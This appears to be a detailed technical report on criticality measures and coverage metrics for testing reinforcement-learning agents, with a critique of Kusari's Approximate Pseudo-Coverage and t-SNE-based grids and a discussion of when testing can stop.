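Westhofen and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet name a best choice for all purposes, and call for experiments to compare the options. The minimum seems natural for a tester looking for failures, since one bad moment is enough to cause a failure. But it doesn't reflect how long the danger lasted, and a long spell of tailgating gives other drivers more opportunities to do something unexpected.

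### Distance from breaking a requirement

Many requirements are more complicated than a limit on one variable. Engineers can write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. An episode then has a robustness value for each requirement, which is positive if the episode meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the rules for building the value up from simple parts:

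- The robustness of "v is at most ε" is ε − v.
- The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values.
- The robustness of "A or B" is the larger of the two values.

"Always" works like a long chain of "and", so its robustness is the minimum over time, while the robustness of "eventually" is the maximum. For example, in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017), the robustness of "x is always greater than 3" is the smallest value of x − 3 over time.

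For cart-pole, the requirement is that the cart always stays within 2.4 units and the pole within 15°, so

robustness = the minimum, over all steps t, of min(2.4 − |xₜ|, 15 − |θₜ|).

This formula fails the check on units. With angles in degrees, the episode that reached 1.8 units and 3° has a robustness of 0.6, and the one that reached 0.6 units and 12° has a robustness of 1.8, so the first is more critical. If the tester measures angles in radians, the values become 0.21 and 0.05, and the second is more critical. Dividing each variable by its limit removes this dependence on units and makes the robustness equal to the smallest normalised margin.

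In tasks with a goal, an "eventually" requirement distinguishes between failures better than between successes. Suppose mountain car's requirement is that the car eventually reaches the flag. A car that stops 0.1 units short gets −0.1, which correctly ranks it above one that stops 0.5 short. But the episode ends as soon as the car arrives, so every success gets a value close to zero, whether the car arrived early or just before time ran out. The share of the permitted steps that the agent used would be a better measure of how close a successful episode came to failing.

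A robustness value near zero is a warning that a small change could reverse the verdict, according to *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022). The warning can be false because, as *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) notes, the value may understate the true distance to a violation. For example, every position satisfies the requirement that the cart is either at or left of the middle, or at or right of it, but the rules for computing robustness give a value of 0 when the cart is exactly in the middle. A large positive value is more reliable, but it only guarantees that small changes to the trajectory won't cause a violation. This guarantee doesn't cover cases where a small change to the start causes a large change in the trajectory.

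### A learned estimate of failure

The measures so far need a tester who can write down the danger as a formula, and they need a completed episode or at least a simulation in progress. A learned predictor can score a starting configuration before anyone runs it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained such a predictor at DeepMind. If x is the starting configuration, Z is all the randomness the tester can't control, and c(x, Z) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the quantity to estimate is

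f(x) = the probability that c(x, Z) = 1.

The obvious way to learn f, running the finished agent many times and fitting a classifier to the results, takes too many episodes when failures are rare. One of the tested agents, which had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken about 300,000 episodes, so collecting enough failures for a classifier would have taken more episodes than the training.

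Uesato and colleagues therefore learned f from earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often. The training log already contained these versions' starts and outcomes, so they did not need to collect extra data. The predictor also received the stage of training and, where relevant, how much random exploration the agent was doing, which let it adjust for the strength of each version. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of ordinary starts, ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

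The experiments tested five agents in each of two environments. In a driving simulator, where a failure was any collision with a wall, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 with random testing to 5 with the predictor-guided search. For the humanoid, it fell from 110,000 to 33. Including the time to train the predictor, the guided search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

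These results depend on the earlier agents failing in similar ways to the final one. If training removes the old weaknesses and creates entirely different ones, the predictor will point the tester to the wrong starts. The predicted probabilities don't have to be accurate. Overestimating every risk by a factor of ten changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the search. A prediction of 0.8 is therefore best used to rank a start against others, especially as a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk.

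If f were known exactly, the quickest way to find one failure would be to run the riskiest start repeatedly with new random events. Uesato and colleagues state this result but draw new batches because their predictor is only approximate. The result implies that criticality alone gives no reason to vary the tests, so a tester who wants different failures also needs a measure of novelty.

A risk-guided search finds more failures than the agent would have in ordinary use, so the tester can't estimate the failure rate directly from the raw count. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by importance sampling. If they ran a type of start ten times as often as it would normally occur, they counted each failure from it as one-tenth of a failure. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead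 of 510,000 for the humanoid. But if the predictor greatly underestimates the risk of some type of failure, a limited number of tests will often miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Later researchers also learned from the training log but used it differently. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, trains a classifier on starting configurations, then alters the parts of a configuration that most affect the predicted risk. It found 50% more failures than sampling in the style of Uesato and colleagues. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the whole episode step by step, including the agent's actions. The model predicts several episodes from each start, and the method averages their predicted risk of ending in failure.

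*DreamTest* also measures how well such predictions rank starts. Xu and colleagues tested their model on parking, a simulated humanoid and a car that steers by camera. Given a random failing start and a random passing start, the model scores the failing one higher about 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for Indago's classifier and 50% for random guessing. Because failures are rare, many high-scoring starts still pass. In parking, where 1.4% of the starts failed, the model's average precision was only 12%.

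### From one episode to a test set

Under most of these measures, no episode can be more critical than a failure. The normalised margin can't fall below 0, and the failure probability can't exceed 1. Robustness can be negative, with lower values for worse violations of the requirement, but in cart-pole the simulation stops as soon as robustness drops below zero. A pseudo-coverage score can therefore be unbounded only if it sums episode scores or counts episodes across a test set.

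The maximum criticality in a test set passes all three earlier checks if the tester divides each variable by its limit. Adding a test can't lower it, and repeating a test can't raise it. But it reaches its highest value with the first failure, so a set with one failure gets the same score as a set with fifty.

The mean fails two of the checks. The two cart-pole episodes have criticalities of 0.75 and 0.80, so their mean is 0.775. Adding a calm episode with a criticality of 0.10 lowers the mean to 0.55, although the tester still has the results of the first two episodes. Repeating the 0.80 episode instead raises the mean to 0.783, although the repeat provides no new information.

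Counting the episodes above a criticality threshold, such as 0.7, is better in one respect, since an extra test never lowers the count. But repeating a critical test still raises it, unless the program removes duplicates first. Even then, a tester could shift the start of a critical test by a millionth of a unit and count it again. The sum of criticalities has the same weakness, and many tests of low criticality can also inflate it. For example, eight episodes with a criticality of 0.10 add as much as one with 0.80.

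### The agent's part in the score

A test's criticality depends on the agent as well as the test. Suppose two cart-pole agents start 0.9 units from the middle with the cart moving outwards. One lets the cart drift to 1.8 units before turning it round, and the other turns it at 1.2. If the pole stays nearly upright, the same test has a criticality of 0.75 for the first agent and 0.50 for the second. If a test set's criticality falls from one version of an agent to the next, the agent may have improved or the tests may have become easier.

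Xu and colleagues measured how much outcomes can change as an agent learns. They took starts that had passed or failed during training and reran them with the final agent.

| Environment | Starts run again | Changed from fail to pass | Changed from pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| Camera-steered car | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

Between 2% and 10% of the verdicts changed. In parking, most changes were improvements, as expected. For the camera-steered car, the final agent failed on more of these starts than the earlier agents had. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because agents often take random exploratory actions during training. Either way, a criticality score from the training log does not reliably predict how the finished agent will perform.

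Westhofen and colleagues note that the acceptable time to collision may also differ between human drivers and automated vehicles. A computer that brakes within a tenth of a second can cope with a gap too short for a person.

A tester who wants to know whether the tests themselves have become harder can run both sets with the same fixed agent, or compute the worst time to collision at the first moment of each episode. The agent has not yet acted at that point, so the score depends only on the starting configuration and on what the vehicles can physically do.

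### Critical decisions

In research on learned agents, "critical state" can also mean a state in which the choice of action matters greatly. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use the term this way in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. On an empty highway, a car can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but when the car in front brakes hard, it must slow down at once. They wanted to help people decide whether to trust an agent by showing them these states.

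They give two ways to find such states. If Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects after taking action a in state s, then s is critical when

(the highest Q(s, a) over all actions) − (the average Q(s, a) over all actions) > a chosen threshold.

The alternative is to measure how randomly the agent acts. A state is critical if the entropy of the agent's action distribution is below a threshold, meaning the agent strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if training rewarded the agent for acting randomly where the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise the agent may act decisively in every state, making them all look critical.

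A state can be critical in this sense without being close to failure, and vice versa. Suppose a cart-pole agent estimates that it will earn another 400 points if it pushes left and 20 if it pushes right. The better action is 190 points above the average of 210, so the decision is critical even if the pole is still far from its limit. If the pole is about to pass its limit and neither push can prevent it, both actions might be worth 1 point, so the gap would be 0.

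The decision points may be more useful places to start a test, because a good agent and a bad one will behave differently there. Biagiola and Tonella describe a method by Tappler and colleagues that uses this idea. It searches for boundary states, from which one action leads to an unsafe state and another does not, and then brings the agent to them. This avoids relying on the agent's own estimates. An agent that never learned to stop at red lights might expect the same reward whether it stops or not, so Q would not show that the decision matters.

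### Closeness to a known bug

Hollander gives no formula for known-bug proximity, his remaining kind of pseudo-coverage, but a simple one would use the distances from the last section. If B is the set of starts from which the agent is known to fail, then

proximity(x) = −(the minimum of d(x, b) over all b in B).

A tester can get the highest possible value, 0, by rerunning a known failure. That makes sense after a developer has tried to fix the bug, because the tester then wants to know whether the old test and similar tests pass. It makes less sense in a search for new bugs. In his later post for Foretellix, Hollander lists finding bugs "far from already-discovered-but-not-yet-fixed bugs" as one possible aim of testing, and for that aim a higher proximity is worse.

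Known failures can still be a good place to begin a search. Uesato and colleagues reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, most recent first. For the humanoid, this found a failure after a median of about 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all of these conditions and still failed from others. In driving, fewer than 20 of the recorded starting conditions were valid tests, and none of them caused a failure.

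Xu and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they counted only new failures, with each method limited to 50 tests. In parking, a search that started from known failures and changed them step by step found 14.5 new failures on average, while picking the riskiest of 3,000 fresh starts found 6.6. For the camera-steered car, the search found 4.7 and the fresh starts 12.2, because the search used many of its tests on failures already in the log. Xu and colleagues counted a failure as new if its configuration differed from every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. A very small change meets that standard, so they also grouped the failures by how the agent behaved.

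## How does Approximate Pseudo-Coverage work, and does it rise when coverage improves?

Approximate Pseudo-Coverage (APC), the cell count that Kusari proposed for visited states, measures novelty and takes no account of danger.

### From states to a score

The calculation runs alongside training and repeats five steps:

1. Run k episodes and store every state the agent visits in a buffer.
2. Project the stored states onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for drawing maps of data with many variables.
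3. Find the limits of the map. For the first batch, lay a grid over this area, with cells of a size that the user chooses. For later batches, adjust the existing grid.
4. Mark every cell that contains at least one projected state.
5. Empty the buffer and start again, keeping the marks from earlier batches.

APC is then the number of marked cells divided by the number of cells in the grid.

Kusari also considered drawing an outline around the states and measuring the area inside it, but the states often form several separate clusters, which makes the outline complicated. The grid needs less computation but overestimates the area somewhat, because a single state marks a whole cell.

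Smaller cells reduce the overestimate but take more computation. They also change the score, since a thousand states can fill every cell of a 100-cell grid but at most 10% of a 10,000-cell grid. Two APC values are therefore comparable only if the cells are the same size, and the paper doesn't give the size it used.

The APC grid extends only as far as the map does, so the score is the share of the map's bounding rectangle that the map fills. The maximum score is 1, but reaching it would not mean that the agent had visited every state. With small cells, a solid round map would score about 0.79 no matter how much of the state space the agent had seen.

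### How t-SNE draws the map

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, set out the calculation. It begins by turning the distances between the original states into similarities. If xᵢ and xⱼ are two states, the similarity of j to i is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / (the sum of the same expression over all states other than i).

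The similarities of all other states to i add up to 1. The width σᵢ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. For each state, t-SNE chooses the width that matches the perplexity, a number the user sets to roughly how many neighbours each state should have. To get a similarity pᵢⱼ for each pair, t-SNE averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and scales the results to add up to 1.

The points on the map have similarities too, but these follow a different curve. If yᵢ and yⱼ are the positions of the two states on the map, then

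qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs).

t-SNE then moves the points around to make the two sets of similarities as alike as possible. It does so by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) over all pairs. Pairs of close neighbours have a large pᵢⱼ and dominate the sum, so pulling neighbours apart costs far more than putting distant states side by side.

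t-SNE is not designed to preserve the ratios between distances. Suppose a state with a σ of 1 has two neighbours, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 3. The nearer one gets 98.2% of the similarity and the farther one 1.8%. To match that ratio on the map with the nearer neighbour still at distance 1, t-SNE would have to place the farther one about 10.4 away. In a real map, the other pairs of points also affect the positions, so the distances will differ from these.

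Kusari chose t-SNE to keep similar states close together on the map, which is reasonable for looking at clusters. However, APC measures the map's area, which t-SNE is not designed to preserve.

### Choosing starts to raise the score

Kusari also proposed increasing coverage by choosing where each episode starts. The method alternates between exploring new starts and returning to starts that have led to a high reward.

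It explores with a rapidly-exploring random tree, a method from robot path planning. The tree begins with one start. The program draws a random point in the space of starts, finds the nearest start already in the tree, and adds a new start a fixed distance from it, towards the random point. For example, cart position and pole angle might both run from −1 to 1, with a fixed distance of 0.1. If the tree contains only (0, 0), drawing (0.6, 0.8) adds a start at (0.06, 0.08). More of the random points fall in large empty regions, so the tree tends to grow towards them. For cart-pole, Kusari's tree covers position and angle but not the two velocities. For the highway, it covers the position of every vehicle.

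The alternative to exploring is to take the start with the highest reward so far and shift it slightly at random. The probability of exploring begins at 1 and shrinks by 0.2% with every episode. It falls below one half after about 350 episodes and is about 0.135 after 1,000. Over 1,000 episodes, the program would explore about 430 times and reuse a high-scoring start about 570 times, with most of the reuse late in training.

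### The two experiments

In cart-pole, Kusari trained agents for 1,000 episodes with a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action. Fifty runs used the original starts and 50 used the new method, with the same random seed for both. At the end, APC was 19.5% higher and reward per episode was 42.3% higher with the new method. Kusari doesn't say whether 19.5% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. A score of 0.40 would rise to 0.478 if it is relative and to 0.595 if it is in percentage points.

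The maps give a similar impression. They still had visible gaps after 600 episodes with the original starts, but almost none after 400 with the new method.

The rise in reward is hard to interpret because the two groups of agents faced different starts. By episode 1,000, the new method was taking about 86% of its starts from near the highest-scoring ones, and these starts may just have been easy. To find out whether the agents had improved, Kusari would have had to run both groups from the same fresh starts after training.

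Longer episodes could also explain the rise in APC. An agent in cart-pole earns a point for every step, so a 42.3% higher reward means that the episodes lasted 42.3% longer and produced 42.3% more states. More states fill more cells, even if they come from the same region. If the states landed at random on the grid, with an average of n per cell, the expected share of occupied cells would be 1 − e⁻ⁿ. That share is 63% with one state per cell and 76% with 1.423, a relative increase of 20%. The closeness to Kusari's 19.5% is accidental, since the paper doesn't report how many states there were per cell, but longer episodes alone could plausibly have produced a rise of that size. Comparing equal numbers of states from each group would have shown whether they did.

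The highway experiment compares one run that used the method with one that didn't. Both APC and reward were higher with the method, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether a different random seed would have reversed the result.

Neither experiment measured whether higher APC helps a tester find failures. Kusari didn't run the finished agents on held-out tests, vary the cell size, or try the tree and the high-scoring starts separately. The experiments show that the method raised the score, but showing that the agent had seen more of the state space would require an independent measure of coverage.

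APC appears to have no published replication or criticism, and Kusari's 2020 preprint remains in its first version. The closest follow-up, *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration* (Schenke and Wallscheid, 2021), doesn't use APC. It cites Kusari in passing for the idea that choosing starting states deliberately may be better than drawing them at random.

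The method estimates how densely the agent has visited each part of the state space by placing a smooth bump over every visited state and adding the bumps up. The next episode starts where this density falls furthest below a user-set target. The method works directly in the physical variables, without a map or a grid. The researchers trained 50 agents per environment with this method and 50 with uniformly random starts, then tested both groups on episodes of equal difficulty.

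| Environment | Median performance, random starts | Median performance, density-based starts |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| Cart-pole | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| Electric motor control | 79.6% | 88.3% |

Performance here means return as a share of the theoretical maximum. The motor agents improved clearly, and the spread between them shrank. In cart-pole, the median fell slightly while the mean rose from 73.7% to 74.1%. Schenke and Wallscheid call this rise statistically significant but doubt that it matters. Their confidence interval is so narrow that they seem to have counted 50,000 test episodes as independent, although these came from only 50 agents per method.

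This result makes it less likely that broader coverage alone explains Kusari's 42.3%, but it isn't a replication. Schenke and Wallscheid used a harder version of cart-pole in which the pole can start at any angle, and even their random starts covered the whole permitted range. If Kusari's original runs used the usual starts near upright, there was much more room for improvement.

### A new state can lower the score

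APC can fall when tests are added. Suppose the states visited so far occupy 40 of 100 cells, for a score of 0.40. The agent then visits a new state that is far from the others on the map. The grid has to grow to 200 cells to include it, and 41 of them are now occupied. APC falls to 0.205, even though the agent has visited one more state than before.

This example assumes that the grid grows while its cells keep their size and their marks. Kusari's pseudocode has a step called AdjustGrid at this point but doesn't explain it, and other methods are possible. The program could keep 100 cells and make each one twice as wide. Up to half of the occupied cells would then merge with others, and the score would be between 0.21 and 0.41. Or the program could keep the grid fixed and ignore states outside it. The score would then never fall, but it would leave out the most unusual states.

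A state would rarely land so far away, according to Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They proved that t-SNE can't place one point much further from the others than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, however extreme the point is in the original data. That bound would allow the grid to double, but in practice they seldom saw a gap of more than 0.2 times the width. If the grid stretched by a fifth, 41 of its 120 cells would be occupied, so APC would still fall, to 0.34. Adding just one column to a ten-by-ten grid would lower it to 41/110, or 0.37.

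More often, t-SNE places the unusual state among ordinary ones. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom had committed fraud. t-SNE mixed the fraudsters with the other users, whereas principal component analysis, a simpler projection, kept most of them apart. t-SNE could likewise place a cart-pole state in which the pole is swinging unusually fast among ordinary states, and if that state lands in an occupied cell, APC doesn't change.

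An outlier can lower APC, but it can raise some simpler coverage measures too much. For example, according to *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a measure based on the size of the box around all visited states can overestimate coverage because of a few extreme values.

### Why areas on the map are unreliable

t-SNE gives crowded and sparse regions similar amounts of room. Each state has its own σᵢ, which is small where states are dense and large where they are sparse, so that every state has about the same number of effective neighbours. The map therefore tends to expand dense regions and compress sparse ones. A good cart-pole agent spends most of its time near the upright position, and those nearly identical states would take up most of the map. The few moments in which the pole almost fell would get a small part of it.

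Bergam and colleagues point out that multiplying all distances by the same number leaves t-SNE's solutions unchanged, because every σᵢ grows by the same factor. For example, one batch of cart-pole states might stay within 0.2 units of the middle and 1° of upright, while another has the same pattern with all four variables ten times as large. The second agent has explored a far wider region, yet both batches have the same maps and the same APC. Kusari's procedure loses this difference because it fits each batch separately.

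Gaps on the map are no more reliable. t-SNE's solutions also stay the same when a constant is added to all the squared distances, which makes the states more equally spaced. Bergam and colleagues used this to build an artificial copy of a biological data set with 2,638 points. The copy had much weaker clusters than the original, but its map was almost indistinguishable. A white space on a map may not correspond to any region the agent failed to visit, although Kusari read the white spaces on the cart-pole maps as gaps in coverage. A tester also cannot turn an empty cell into a new test, because t-SNE only positions the states it is given and has no formula for converting a position back into a state.

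The user's settings also matter. Biologists often compare two groups of cells by how densely they fill the same map. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter found in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023) that a population could seem to exist in only one group, then vanish when they changed the number of neighbours used to draw the map. Comparing two test sets by their area on a map has the same weakness. The tester should at least repeat the comparison with several perplexities and random seeds.

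Any method of drawing the map would leave some distortion. Li and Mossel prove that when points are spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, any flat map of limited size must put most of them very close to a point that was originally far away. Their result applies as the number of points and dimensions grows without limit, so it is a greater concern for the highway's 20 positions and velocities than for cart-pole's four variables. In cart-pole, the unreliable scale and uneven areas are already enough to spoil the score.

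### Why separate maps don't match

Even a perfect map of each batch would not be enough, because APC combines cells from different maps. t-SNE depends only on the distances between points, so rotating, reflecting or shifting a finished map gives an equally good one. The top left cell may therefore contain falling poles in one batch and upright poles in the next.

APC can therefore rise even when the agent visits no new states. Suppose the first map is a triangle that fills the lower left of a ten-by-ten grid, including the diagonal, and so occupies 55 cells. The agent then visits exactly the same states again, but t-SNE rotates the map by half a turn. The triangle now fills the upper right, so the two maps together occupy all 100 cells and APC rises from 0.55 to 1.00. This calculation counts each cell once, which is presumably what Kusari intended, since adding the two counts would give 110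 occupied cells out of 100.

A program can make such rotations less likely by starting every map from the same simple projection. But small changes in the data can also rearrange a map. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in two clear clusters, each point described by 2,000 numbers. When they added one point at the clusters' centre, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. The researchers chose that point to disrupt the map, and data with only four variables should be more stable. However, Kusari's procedure does not check whether two maps agree.

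APC therefore does not reliably rise when coverage improves. It can fall when the agent reaches a new state, rise when the agent revisits old ones, and stay the same when the agent explores a region ten times as wide. It may still rise with coverage in many ordinary cases, as it did on cart-pole, but a tester who sees only the score can't tell which case applies.

### Possible repairs

One solution is to fit the projection once and reuse it for every batch. Principal component analysis is suitable because it produces a fixed formula. It finds the directions in which a reference set of states varies most, and the tester can project every later state onto the first two. If the tester also fixes the borders of the grid, each cell covers the same states in every batch, so adding a state can't lower the score. States beyond the borders can go into extra cells around the edge.

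But two directions may leave out most of the variation. If the 20 positions and velocities on the highway varied independently and by equal amounts, any two directions would capture only a tenth of the variance, and states that differ only in the remaining 18 directions would share a cell. Li and Mossel give an example of ten tight clusters, all equally far apart, that t-SNE separates but principal component analysis does not. The directions also depend on the reference set, so a variable that hardly changed there will get little weight later, even if a new agent makes it vary a lot.

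For a single comparison, such as between two finished test sets, a tester could instead put all the states on one t-SNE map and count the cells that each set occupies. Each cell would then cover the same part of the map for both sets. But the map would still distort areas, and adding a third test set would require a new map.

The other main fix is to count cells in the physical variables themselves. *SFP* (2022), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, uses 1,000 cubic cells for one task and 100 for another. This approach works well when only a few variables matter, and each empty cell describes a situation the tester can try to create.

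With more variables, the cells have to become very coarse. *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?* (2020) sets the number of intervals per variable to (N/5)^(1/d), rounded up, where N is the number of states and d the number of variables. The aim is five states per cell if the states are spread evenly. A hundred cart-pole episodes of 500 steps give 50,000 states and ten intervals for each of the four variables. For 20 highway variables, the same number of states gives only two intervals each, so a car's position along the road would be recorded only as the nearer or the farther half. Even then, there would be about a million cells, and 50,000 states could fill at most 5% of them.

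Counting combinations of two variables at a time requires far fewer cells. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a criterion of this type for reinforcement learning. With ten intervals per variable, the highway's 20 variables form 190 pairs and 19,000 cells, instead of 10²⁰. The tester would see whether the tests had combined a high speed with a small gap, but not whether they had done so while a third car was changing lanes.

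Schenke and Wallscheid's density estimate avoids hard cell borders but has similar drawbacks. The user must choose the width of the bumps, which matters much as cell size does, and must know the limits of the state space in advance. The calculation also slows down when there are many states with many variables. Schenke and Wallscheid suggest that the method could choose test cases as well as training starts, but they did not try this.

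### Training data and test data

Kusari describes the purpose of APC as finding gaps in a model's test data, but the algorithm collects its states while the agent is still training. Coverage of those states shows what the agent had a chance to learn from, rather than where someone has tested the finished agent.

A high coverage score from training can include states that the finished agent has never faced. For example, an untrained cart-pole agent lets the pole fall in many different ways, and all of those states count toward the score. The final network, which doesn't take the random actions used in training, may act quite differently in them.

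Applying APC to a finished agent would remove some of the metric's problems. The tester could run all the episodes first, then draw one map and lay one grid over it, without having to adjust the grid or combine separate maps. The distorted areas would remain, and so would the problem of comparing one test set with another.

The score would also depend on how good the agent is. A skilled cart-pole agent stays close to balance, so it would have lower coverage in the physical variables than a poor one. To get a high score from the better agent, a tester would have to start it in more difficult positions. That might be useful, but Kusari's method for choosing starts would need to change. It explores around starts with high rewards, where the agent succeeds, but a tester looking for failures should explore around those with low rewards.

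Training data can still serve as a reference for tests. The survey describes criteria that divide each state variable's training range into equal sections and measure the share of sections that the tests reach. If the pole's angular velocity ranged from −3 to 3 radians per second in training and the tests reached seven of ten sections, the score for that variable would be 70%. The denominator is fixed, and the tester can use the missed sections to decide what to try next. But a test in which the pole swings at 4 radians per second lies outside all ten sections. The tester has good reason to include it because the agent has never trained on such a state, and a separate count of states beyond the training range would give credit for it.

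## When can testing stop if there is no 100%?

APC's denominator changes with the map, so a tester can't choose a value at which to stop. Testers can get a stopping point either by fixing a list of items to cover in advance, which makes 100% meaningful again, or by estimating from the tests already run how much those tests have missed.

A useful denominator must let the tester calculate a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae set out these two conditions in a 2015 report on testing autonomous robots, according to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024). The number of kilometres driven doesn't meet both conditions because a car can always drive further, and neither does the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are.

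### Fixing the list in advance

A grid over the starting configurations can meet both conditions if there are few variables. Dividing each of cart-pole's starting variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells, and the tester can run a test in every cell in about five minutes at the speed Lin and colleagues measured. For Humanoid's 47 variables, even two intervals each would give 1.4 × 10¹⁴ cells, and testing them all would take over a million years.

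Testers often shorten the list by counting combinations of only a few variables at a time. Hollander describes all-pairs testing, which uses two variables at a time, as a choice for testers who have no time to work out which combinations matter. The table shows how the list grows with the number of variables in each combination, using ten intervals per variable. The last column gives the combined score of ten cart-pole tests. In the first test, every variable is in its lowest interval, in the second, every variable is in its second-lowest, and so on.

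| Variables per combination | Items for cart-pole (4 variables) | Items for the highway (20 variables) | Score of the ten cart-pole tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 200 | 100% |
| Two | 600 | 19,000 | 10% |
| Three | 4,000 | 1,140,000 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 10²⁰ | 0.1% |

The ten tests reach every interval of every variable but never combine a cart far to the left with a pole leaning right. As few as 100 well-chosen tests can cover all 600 pairs of intervals, because each test contains six of them. These tests could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

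Hollander advises combining variables where the tester suspects an interaction. His example is a chip with a memory buffer and a controller that has five states. If the tester fears trouble when the buffer is full in a particular state, the list should have ten items, two for each state, one with the buffer full and one with it not full. But whatever fills the buffer may also make some states unlikely, so a few of the ten may take a lot of work to reach.

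A tester can avoid this difficulty by listing things they control throughout the test. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this with actions. The tester starts k steps before a boundary state, from which a wrong action leads to an unsafe state, and forces every sequence of k actions. With A actions to choose from, there are Aᵏ sequences for each boundary state. Cart-pole has two actions, so five steps need 32 tests and 20 steps need about a million. Full coverage is therefore achievable only for short sequences.

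### Criteria made for reinforcement learning

Ying Shi, Beibei Yin and Zheng Zheng proposed six coverage criteria in *Multi-granularity coverage criteria for deep reinforcement learning systems* (2024). The denominators come from the ranges of states and actions that the agent explored during training. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* summarises the criteria.

K-Multisection State Coverage is the measure that divides each variable's training range into K equal sections. If there are d variables,

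K-Multisection State Coverage = sections reached / (K × d).

State Boundary Coverage measures whether the tests reach the ends of the training ranges. Cart-pole has four variables with two ends each, so tests that reach six of the eight ends would naturally score 75%. A test set can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A thousand ordinary episodes may fill the middle sections of every variable without coming near the ends, while a few extreme episodes may reach the ends but leave much of the middle empty.

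K-Multisection Action Coverage and Action Boundary Coverage apply the same rules to the agent's actions. They make sense for a car that can turn its steering wheel to any angle, because the tester may want to know whether the tests ever made the agent steer hard. In cart-pole, almost any episode contains a push in each direction, so the score would usually reach 100% after one episode.

State-Action Coverage is the number of different state-action pairs in the tests divided by the number of possible pairs. If cart-pole's states are divided into 10,000 cells, its two actions give 20,000 possible pairs. But a trained agent that takes no random actions always chooses the same action in the same state, so it can use both actions in a cell only if its choice changes somewhere inside that cell. If this happens in 1,000 cells, the agent can produce at most 11,000 pairs, or 55% of the total. An agent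 that switched erratically between left and right could score higher without being tested any better.

The remaining criterion, Optimized State Coverage, counts single variables, pairs or larger combinations, as in the table above.

An older group of criteria counts parts of the network instead. The survey describes a 2020 study by Trujillo and colleagues that measured what share of an agent's neurons were active, either within one episode or cumulatively over several. The total number of neurons is known, so the tester can calculate a percentage. But some neurons may never activate for any input, and a high score would not show which situations the agent had met. Whether such scores predict failures has to be tested separately.

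Coverage of states outside the training range needs its own denominator. *DeepCruiser* (2018) provides one for recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. It groups the network's internal states into cells and measures the share of cells visited in training that the tests also visit. A second score measures coverage of cells that training did not visit but that lie within k steps of those it did. In cart-pole, for example, tests might reach 1,500 of the 2,000 cells visited in training (75%) and 30 of the 600 neighbouring cells (5%). Separate scores prevent high coverage of ordinary states from hiding low coverage of unusual ones.

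### Cells that no test can reach

A list taken from the training ranges still contains states that the finished agent can't reach. Suppose a cart-pole agent never lets the pole lean more than 3° or the cart move more than 1.2 units from the middle. If the tester divides the permitted range of each variable into ten intervals, the agent's angles lie in four intervals and its positions in six. The tests can reach at most 24 of the 100 combinations of angle and position, however long the tester continues.

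Some combinations are impossible for any agent, such as two cars on the highway occupying the same place. Hollander notes that verification languages let the tester mark combinations that will never appear, which removes them from the denominator. But whether the agent can let the pole lean to 10° depends on the whole neural network, and the tester usually has no proof either way.

Removing every cell that is still empty would raise the score to 100% without further testing. It might also remove the cells that matter most, since an agent with a rare weakness may let the pole lean to 10° even if a sound agent never could. A score of 24% could therefore mean that testing is complete or that the tests have missed the failures.

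### Why a flat curve is not enough

Testers often plot coverage against the number of tests and stop when the curve flattens. But in the typical project Hollander describes, engineers respond to a flat stretch by writing new scenarios to reach what the tests have missed, and the curve rises again.

In cart-pole, for example, a tester who used the narrow default starts would probably stop finding new cells after a few hundred episodes, because a good agent would stay close to balance. Starting the cart 0.9 units off centre would immediately produce new ones. The flat curve would show only that a generator using the default starts had little more to find. The curve can also flatten for a generator that adapts to earlier results, if the generator gets "stuck in one groove", as Hollander puts it, and keeps producing variations on a few successful tests.

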